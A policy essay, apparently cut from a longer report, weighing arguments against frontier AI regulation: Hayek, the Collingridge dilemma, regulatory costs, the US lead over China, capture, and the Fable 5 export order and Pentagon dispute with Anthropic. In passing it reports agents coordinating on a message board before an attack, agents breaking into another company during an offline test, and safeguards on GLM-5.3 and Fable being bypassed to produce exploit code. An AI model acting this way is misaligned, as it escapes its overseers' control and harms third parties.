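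These claims don't all depend on each other. Someone might trust officials to write excellent rules and still oppose those rules for fear of China, while someone unconcerned about China might think officials know too little to regulate anything so new. Refuting one claim therefore doesn't defeat the case, though the case may then apply to fewer rules.

### Hayek and the knowledge inside companies

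The argument about knowledge is much older than AI. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that a central planner can't run an economy well because nobody can gather the necessary knowledge in one place. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about local properties unknown to any ministry. Turning such facts into statistics removes the details that make them useful. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

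This argument is strong against detailed capability rules for ordinary uses of AI. Nurses, accountants and programmers find out every day what a model does well in their own work, and no agency could collect everything they learn. A rule that forbade models to discuss drug doses, for example, might protect a few patients but deprive thousands of nurses of a useful check.

Hayek's argument fits safety research less well. Most of the knowledge about testing and containing frontier models belongs to a fairly small number of specialists, and much of it is scientific. Hayek accepted that a group of well-chosen experts may command scientific knowledge best, though he warned that someone still has to choose them. Government can hire such people if it pays enough. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. By then, British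 and American government evaluators had tested the model's hacking ability and found it well below that of the latest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking, but it suggests that officials can keep up on a narrow question.

Companies will still know things that no outside expert does, such as which safeguard barely worked or which test the staff ran in a hurry. But that knowledge doesn't always reach the people who make decisions. OpenAI's leaders didn't know about the message board their agents were using before the Hugging Face attack.

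A bigger difficulty is that Hayek's man on the spot needs prices as well as local knowledge. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. AI developers face no price that reflects the danger their models create for strangers. Hayek's reasoning would therefore support making developers pay for the risk and letting their engineers choose the methods, which is roughly the purpose of liability law and insurance.

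In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that government could ban poisonous substances, or require precautions in their use, without damaging competition. He was more critical of planning by organized industries, which he described as a halfway house between central planning and competition that few people like when they see it. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting up could become a case of this if it made them all use the same methods.

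### The Collingridge dilemma

Officials may know more in a few years, but by then they may find it much harder to act. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the "dilemma of control". An American official in 1905 could have changed how the automobile developed but had no way to foresee smog and suburbs. By 1960 both were obvious, but few cities could afford to rebuild.

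Opponents of early AI rules have good examples of regulators failing to predict how AI would develop. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, with rules that depended mainly on a system's purpose. ChatGPT, which has no single purpose, came out 19 months later, and the European Union scrambled to modify the act, according to CSIS.

Training methods have changed just as quickly. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their computing power. In that estimate, pretraining's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to about 7% by late 2026, while the share for post-training, the later rounds of training, rises from about 5% to 55%. A law from 2023 that covered only pretraining would now miss most of the training. California's law also counts the computing power used in later training,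 so careful drafting can solve part of the problem.

Supporters of early rules can point out that AI quickly becomes hard to control. A developer that publishes a model's weights immediately loses the power to withdraw it. Lawmakers can also drop a rule and later want it back. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models. CSIS calls this requirement one of the bill's most controversial provisions and notes that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains it. Two years after the veto, the Hugging Face attack led members of Congress to propose a similar requirement. S.B. 1047's version might not have prevented the attack, but two years of experience with it would have been useful to Congress.

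Because prediction is so unreliable, Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct and working hard to find out when they have gone wrong, rather than waiting. This advice applies to laws as well as technologies. Congress could give a statute an expiry date, or let a regulator update the technical details every year. A developer could give a model to a limited group of users before publishing its weights. Congress can repeal a bad rule, though it often takes years, but nobody can recall published weights. Collingridge's test therefore favors some caution about both irreversible releases and statutes that specify technical methods.

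*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that builds on the dilemma, points out that controlling a risk also takes administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support, so the companies' knowledge alone isn't enough.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has written against technology regulation for decades, made the best-known case for acting late in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies and business models, and that society should deal with problems as they appear. American internet policy in the 1990s came close to this approach. A 1996 law protected websites from most liability for what their users posted, and the Clinton administration declared in 1997 that the private sector should lead. American companies went on to dominate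 the internet, but they also had a huge home market, excellent universities and plenty of venture capital, which makes it hard to tell how much light regulation contributed.

The usual argument for leaving AI development to companies is that regulators notice the harm from allowing something dangerous much more than the harm from delaying something useful. An official who approves a dangerous drug may have to explain the deaths to Congress. If the official delays a good drug, the patients who die waiting for it usually never find out that it could have saved them. The investor Marc Andreessen took this argument to its extreme in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". That is an exaggeration, but delays can cause deaths. Suppose that a model would lead to a medicine that saves 40,000 lives a year. A rule that delayed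 the medicine by three months would lead to the deaths of 10,000 people whom nobody could identify.

Permissionless innovation suits most products built on AI models. If a startup sells a tax assistant that makes mistakes, its customers find out, complain and switch to another. The harm is small and reversible, and the next company learns from it. This approach doesn't work when the harm is too large to learn from or falls on people who never chose the product.

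Thierer's rule allows an exception when someone can make a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. Many people who accept his default could therefore support some rules for frontier models, at least to prevent hacking, where the evidence is strongest.

### What regulation has cost other industries

The most famous attempt to measure unseen losses is economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the drug law Congress passed in 1962. Before then, a company could usually sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration objected within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180. The new law required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the agency's approval.

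Peltzman used data from before 1962 to model how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market. The model predicted that companies would keep introducing drugs at about the same rate after 1962, but the average fell from about 42 a year between 1951 and 1962 to about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. He found little sign that the law had mainly kept out useless drugs, and he estimated that, on balance, it cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

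Peltzman probably blamed the law for too much of the fall in new drugs, because the number was already declining before 1962 and also fell in other countries. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s but about threefold in Britain. By that comparison, the American law still had a large effect. Peltzman also seems to have underestimated the law's benefits. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products that had reached the market before 1962, it found more than 1,000 ineffective.

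The study is a fair warning about licensing frontier models, and the size of AI companies doesn't weaken it, since many drug makers were large too. The MONITOR Act would make the same change that Congress made for drugs in 1962, when it began requiring the regulator's approval instead of letting companies proceed if the regulator didn't respond. But much of the delay for drugs came from years of clinical trials to prove that they worked. No leading AI bill requires trials like that, although the FRONTIER Act's risk standard would require someone to estimate a model's benefits.

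Ariel Dora Stern's 2017 study of medical devices may be a better guide to government testing. She found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device to the FDA waited 34% longer for approval (about 7.2 months) than the next company. She estimated that this delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing the device to market. The novelty of the technology made little difference, but approvals became much faster after the agency published objective guidelines. A company at the AI frontier will often be the first to bring regulators a new ability. A regulator that published its tests in advance could avoid some of this delay, though developers might then train their models to pass those tests.

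More recent evidence comes from Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave the store and cut the number of new ones by half. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law reduced the value consumers got from apps by about a third in the long run. The loss is so large because nobody can predict which apps will succeed, so some of the apps that were never released would have been hits.

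The study has no clean comparison group, because developers sell the same apps worldwide. Google was also removing apps for its own reasons, including more than 700,000 in 2017. The study doesn't put a value on the privacy people gained.

Even if its numbers are right, they are a poor guide to how rules would affect a few very large companies. The GDPR applied to hobbyists, many of whom would rather delete an app than study a European regulation. Google won't abandon Gemini just because it has to publish a safety framework. Rules for large companies could still affect small ones indirectly, because thousands of small companies build products on frontier models, and a rule that delayed the models would delay those products.

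A sudden jump in legal duties can also discourage companies from growing. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French labor rules that apply once a company has 50 employees. Companies just below that size innovated less, and the researchers estimated that the rules reduced innovation in France by about 5%. The lost inventions were mostly minor improvements. An AI company nearing a legal threshold might also innovate less, but probably not if the threshold is hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

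### The cost of obeying AI laws

One of the most detailed official estimates of an AI rule's cost comes from California's privacy agency, which adopted regulations in 2025 on automated decisions, cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. The agency first estimated that they would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year, then lowered the estimate to about $1.2 billion after narrowing the rules. The rules apply to more than 50,000 businesses, so even the lower figure averages over $20,000 each, a noticeable expense for a small company.

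Laws for frontier developers cover far fewer companies. Suppose a developer hires 50 people at $400,000 a year each to handle its legal duties, at a total cost of $20 million a year. That would be 4% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, the level at which the main duties in California's frontier law begin, and 0.04% for a company with sales of $50 billion.

The added cost may be even lower, because CSIS finds that the frontier AI laws states have passed largely match what the industry already does. Critics could reply that rules that change so little can't bring much benefit either. But requiring companies to continue these practices is useful if they might otherwise stop, and several have already weakened their promises.

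For the largest developers, delay matters much more than paperwork. If a model would earn $1 billion a month, a 60-day wait costs its developer up to $2 billion, a hundred times the cost of the compliance staff in the example. Some of those sales would only be postponed, so the true loss is smaller, but it would still far exceed the cost of writing reports.

### The Trump administration's reasons

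The administration has argued since its first weeks that regulation could slow AI development. TVC News' *U.S. pushes for less AI regulation at Paris Summit* (2025) reports that Vice President J.D. Vance told other governments at the February 2025 summit that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In the same speech, he warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

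That November, Trump wrote that "overregulation by the States" was threatening an engine of economic growth, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). He complained about having 50 different sets of state rules, accused some states of trying to build diversity policies into AI models, and said that China could easily catch up unless Congress created a single federal standard. His complaint about the 50 sets of rules is an argument against inconsistency, which a strict federal law would fix as well as a weak one.

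Trump has also objected to foreign control. He told Asian and Pacific leaders on November 19, 2026 that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. News outlets differ on what he said next. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* has "globalist regulation". The first wording would cover an American safety law, while the second would mainly concern international rules. "Globalist" seems more natural for a speech to foreign leaders, but in both versions he also rejected anything meant to "control" or "stifle" the technology.

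Competition with China is the administration's most important reason, because it could count against even an otherwise excellent rule. The argument combines three claims: rules would slow American companies, the delay would be longer than the American lead, and China accepts no limits of its own.

### How far behind China is

CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation office, has one of the more careful methods of measuring the lead. It gives each AI model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of many models on many tests.

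In an evaluation published in May, CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek's model had an even chance. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the gap appeared to be only about two months.

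Other estimates are similar. Since 2023, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind on a general index from the research group Epoch AI. In July, CAISI (2026) compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier American models. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, tested the same model's hacking ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* examined its successor, GLM-5.3. Trump gave a much higher figure in September, saying the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

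| Source | What it covers | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
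| Trump, September 2026 | No stated measure | At least 12 months |

The percentage gap between two models' scores is a poor measure of how far apart they are in time, because strong models get similar scores on easy tests. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one set of mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a harder test, which involved rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. The same limitation applies to an October report by Bloomberg Intelligence that seems to show a smaller US lead. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports that it put the best Chinese model only 3% behind on a public benchmark, with a score of 81.1 against 83.4.

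The lead is therefore probably four to nine months. These estimates mostly compare publicly available models, so unreleased models in either country could make the real lead larger or smaller.

### Whether rules would use up the lead

Some rules wouldn't slow American companies at all. Reporting an incident, for example, doesn't interrupt a training run. The review in Gottheimer and Lawler's bill could delay a release by 30 to 60 days, but the developer could keep training the next model during the review, so the delays wouldn't add up from one model to the next.

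Delays can add up if a company has to wait before using each model to build its successor. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would cause a total delay of 3.5 to 5 months, which would use up most or all of a four-month lead but only about half of an eight-month one. A licensing system with no deadline could use up any lead.

A delay in American releases might also slow Chinese companies. Many people in the industry believe that those companies improve their models partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Several leading Chinese developers deny this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If it is true, a later American release would also delay their copying, so the American lead would shrink by less than the full delay.

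Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Trump's statements show the same difficulty. He opposed state rules in 2025, saying China could easily catch up, and in September 2026 he refused to apply the "brakes", saying the United States was so far ahead. If both a small lead and a large one count against rules, the size of the lead doesn't determine whether to have them.

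Qian also doubts some common reasons for expecting China to catch up soon. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and Chinese developers are mainly short of advanced chips. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Power also depends on how widely a country's army and factories use AI, and China may do better there. But safety rules for a few frontier developers would have little effect on how quickly American factories adopt existing models.

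### China's own limits

Since August 2023, China has required providers of public AI services that could influence opinion to register their models with the government and pass a security assessment before release. The United States has no such requirement. Zhang and colleagues also describe a 2025 technical standard that covers 31 kinds of risk. But they conclude that China's measures mostly target content and security, including a requirement that models uphold "core socialist values". A model could pass on every political question and still be dangerous if a hacker used it.

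China has shown some signs of concern about larger dangers. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In the summer of 2026, President Xi Jinping called for technology that is "always under human control", Daily Sabah reports. In September he and Trump agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, and after their November meeting China announced a pledge to cooperate more closely on AI. Neither agreement limits what either country may build.

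Chinese companies have also shown some restraint, with mixed results. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to finish safety checks, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, later reported that simple techniques often got past the model's safeguards (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

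China does accept some limits on AI, but its published rules do little to restrict the most dangerous abilities. That is a reason to be careful about long American delays. It is also a reason to help American defenders prepare, because hackers can already download a capable Chinese model whatever Congress decides.

### Buying time with export controls

The United States could also lengthen its lead by keeping advanced chips from Chinese developers. Amodei makes this argument in a passage that Qian quotes, saying that a large lead gives democracies "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively".

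Some recent evidence suggests that controls work. In the fall of 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting American chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has allegedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. It also suggests that models with published weights, many of them Chinese, could come to lag by as much as nine months, up from three to six, partly because American companies now protect their models better against distillation. If so, the controls and protections would add at least three months to the lag, which is longer than the longest review in Gottheimer and Lawler's bill.

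The Bloomberg Intelligence report is more skeptical because Chinese researchers are learning to get more out of chips made in China. Controls also risk retaliation. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and the ministry can restrict minerals that American manufacturers need. Controls might also make Xi less willing to agree to shared limits.

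Qian's question also applies to export controls. Extra months of lead make development safer only if companies or the government use them for safety work. If American companies keep racing each other, export controls will leave China further behind without giving anyone more time to test a model.

### Commercial motives and existing law

Commercial motives protect a developer's customers much better than they protect strangers, as in the chemical industry. The claim that new rules would add little therefore depends largely on existing law, which already covers a great deal of AI. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster used a chatbot, and a bank that uses a model to judge loans must still obey anti-discrimination laws. The FDA has authorized more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. Existing regulators know their industries well, and a new AI agency could easily duplicate or contradict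 their work. For most uses of AI, this is a good reason not to create a separate set of rules.

Existing law covers the development of frontier models much less well. The main federal hacking statute applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, so prosecutors would find it hard to use against a developer whose agents broke into another company during a test that was supposed to stay offline. A victim could sue for negligence, but only after the damage. The FDA can inspect a factory that makes AI-equipped scanners, but no federal agency is responsible for routinely inspecting the tests a frontier developer runs on its own computers.

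## Capture of the regulator and misuse of its power

If Congress had a federal agency inspect frontier developers, the companies could gain control of the agency and turn its rules to their own advantage. The government could also use the agency's power over models to get things unrelated to safety. These are separate objections, though people often combine them, and their remedies can conflict. For example, freeing officials from the companies' influence may also give them more room to abuse their power.

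### Stigler's theory

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation themselves, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for [their] benefit". Economists had mostly assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Stigler pointed out that a government can do things for a company that the company can't do itself, such as banning new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

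Companies tend to win contests over regulation because each has more at stake than any voter. Suppose a rule would move $300 million a year from 300 million people to three companies. Each company would gain $100 million a year, so it will spend a few million on lobbyists. Most people won't take an afternoon to read the draft rule when it would take only $1 a year from them.

The theory is better at explaining why such rules appear than why they end. Congress began dismantling the airline board's controls in 1978 although most of the big airlines objected, and it deregulated trucking two years later against the wishes of the truckers and their union. Sam Peltzman's 1976 version of the theory allows for such defeats. In it, politicians balance the industry's support against the voters', so the industry rarely gets everything it wants.

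### How capture could happen in AI

The simplest way for a rule to favor large companies is to impose a fixed cost that they can bear and small ones can't. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs every developer $20 million a year. A rival with $100 million in revenue gives up, and a large developer earns an extra $50 million from the rival's former customers. The large developer ends up $30 million better off, though it could truthfully say the rule is expensive.

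Europe's privacy law may have had this kind of effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that a week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for European visitors, and the market for those vendors was 17% more concentrated. Google gained market share. But, as with the law's effect on apps, this is a poor guide to how rules for a few very large developers would work.

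Companies can also write the rules, often because officials don't know enough to write them alone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which the company is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic hopes this work will become the basis of binding rules for the whole industry. The criteria are sensible, and the company has invited other developers to join. But a developer that publishes its weights can't add a filter to copies people have already downloaded, so it might want a very different standard from the companies drafting this one.

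People also move between the companies and government. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the federal institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic also recruited Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California working group on frontier AI. Such moves don't prove favoritism, and research on them is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. A study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who later left for private firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skills. An AI regulator that banned such moves would also struggle to hire anyone who had worked on a frontier model.

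Outside auditors create a similar problem if they depend on the companies they judge. Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects auditors to compete to give their customers the least trouble, until developers have little reason besides fear of lawsuits to avoid an auditor who approves them without real scrutiny.

Each of these routes could also lead to rules that are too weak, which would suit companies that want fewer duties. In 2025 a political group called Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Money from either side can buy influence over a future regulator.

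### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation of capture in October 2025, when he posted that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. On a podcast the following March, he said Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models" (MRC Free Speech America, 2026).

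That August, Sacks compared a federal AI agency to a DMV, the state motor vehicle office that Americans associate with long waits. He predicted that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and put the United States at a disadvantage against China (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Sacks added that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he himself considers it "too powerful to centralize".

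The complaint about queues doesn't depend on capture, since an honest but understaffed agency would also be slow. Letting developers go ahead if the agency misses a deadline would mostly solve that problem. Capture is harder to prevent, because a company can influence even an agency that meets every deadline.

In the post that set off this exchange, Amodei had already written that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. As Kahn reports, he pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to burden startups with paperwork, but a weaker one for a company growing toward the threshold. The exemptions also don't help startups that build on other companies'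 published weights if a rule stops those companies from publishing them.

Supporters of regulation also reply that a captured agency could hardly be more lenient than the current system, in which AI companies set their own thresholds, run their own tests and decide whether to release a model. This answers the worry that capture would weaken the rules, but Stigler's main worry was that companies would use the law to keep out competitors. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning couldn't forbid a newcomer to release a model, whereas a captured licensing agency could.

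People outside Sacks's side of politics also worry about capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Telling a sincere proposal from a self-serving one

Motives are poor evidence, partly because they are often mixed. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers supported the same laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists objected to drinking, and the bootleggers wanted the legal shops closed. Even Sacks conceded on the podcast that Anthropic's motives might be ideological. Sacks also has his own interests, since he is a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune investing in technology companies, as Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying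 to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has suggested a stricter test for capture. A critic should say what policy would serve the public, then show that the actual policy departs from it in the industry's favor and that the industry worked to cause that departure. The public accusations against Anthropic offer some evidence that the company lobbied, but much less evidence that the resulting laws are worse for the public.

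The changes a company requests to a bill reveal more than its speeches do. OpenAI's chief executive toured the world in 2023 calling for AI regulation while, as *TIME* reported, the company lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act that would have applied to it. In 2024, Anthropic asked California to remove a new state agency from S.B. 1047 and to limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After lawmakers made many of its changes, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company trying to use the law to shut out rivals would have had good reason to keep the agency, so Anthropic's request counts against Sacks's theory. The request is weaker evidence that Anthropic was sincere, because a company that simply wanted fewer duties would have asked for the same cuts.

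It would also help to know whether a company still supports a government power after officials use it against the company. Anthropic had said that government should be able to block dangerous models, and in June 2026 the government blocked two of Anthropic's models.

### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on June 9, 2026. It released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos only to a small number of trusted organizations, for defending software. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

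Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It later traced their concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. The researchers had prompted Fable to find several software flaws, and in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

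Anthropic says every other model it tested, including some of its own older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, blocking Fable protected hardly anyone. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence.

The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations let the department require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

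Neither power had been used for an order like this before. The department had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in published opinions since 2009 that remote access to software generally isn't one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department didn't already have it. The order also applied to citizens of every foreign country, including close allies, while the rule about military intelligence names particular countries.

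On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted organizations from the order on Mythos. He lifted all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work with its testers, and computing power for its research. Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune reported. That phrase could cover almost anything, though he may have meant only that the model was harder to use for hacking.

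No court decided whether the order was legal, so a later administration could try the same thing. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order but dropped the case once the models were back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The episode also worried other governments. Kahn cites a *Financial Times* report that Britain was studying what losing access to American models would cost the country.

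The public evidence doesn't show that officials had a hidden motive. Fable's abilities gave them a real reason to worry about hacking, and they may have thought they had to act within hours. But they published no reasons, so people outside government could not tell whether the order was justified or arbitrary.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. In fall 2025 it told the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, saying Claude was not safe for either.

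On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential. Amodei refused in public. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on unrelated work. The following week, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

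Anthropic sued over each designation and has won one case and lost the other. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which it wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged.

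On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system to disrupt it, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defense work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

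The courts interpreted different laws, but they also viewed the facts differently. Judge Lin found that the restrictions on military use existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them once the model was on the military's systems. The appeals court relied on the company's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude itself. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that, according to the record, Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments and intercepted messages about violence. A commander could reasonably worry about such refusals, but the department could have bought a different model, and that worry doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

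On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

### Less power or clearer power

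Some people conclude from these events that government should have less power over models. An administration that will blacklist a company over two contract terms might also delay that company's next license until it gives in. Several bills would increase the temptation to use regulation this way. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce, who issued the Fable order, suspend a model. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would have the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, review new models.

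Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, draws the opposite lesson. He objects that officials were caught by surprise, used powers Congress never designed for AI, and gave the company no due process. He doesn't say whether the Fable order was wise, but he wants Congress to create powers suited to the job. Anthropic took the same view on the day it received the order. It still wanted government to be able to block unsafe models, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." That is consistent with its earlier position, though it also let the company support the power in general while objecting to its first use.

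The case for clearer powers is stronger in one respect, because rejecting an AI licensing law would leave officials with the powers they used in June. To reduce the government's power, Congress would have to narrow existing export and procurement laws.

But a statute is no guarantee either. The procurement law behind the second designation already entitled companies to notice and a chance to respond. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says in its petition that the court excused the department's failure to provide either because doing so would not have changed the decision. A new AI law would also leave the old powers in place unless it provided otherwise, so an official who found its procedures too slow could send another export-control letter. Congress would therefore need to make the new procedure the only way to block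 a model's release, at least within the United States.

### The First Amendment

The Constitution's protection of free speech already limits what government can do to a company that criticizes it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials can't use their power over businesses to punish or suppress speech they dislike. Judge Lin relied on that case in ruling for Anthropic. The appeals court rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms. A developer that depends on a government license would find retaliation even harder to prove, because officials could nearly always give a technical reason for delaying the license.

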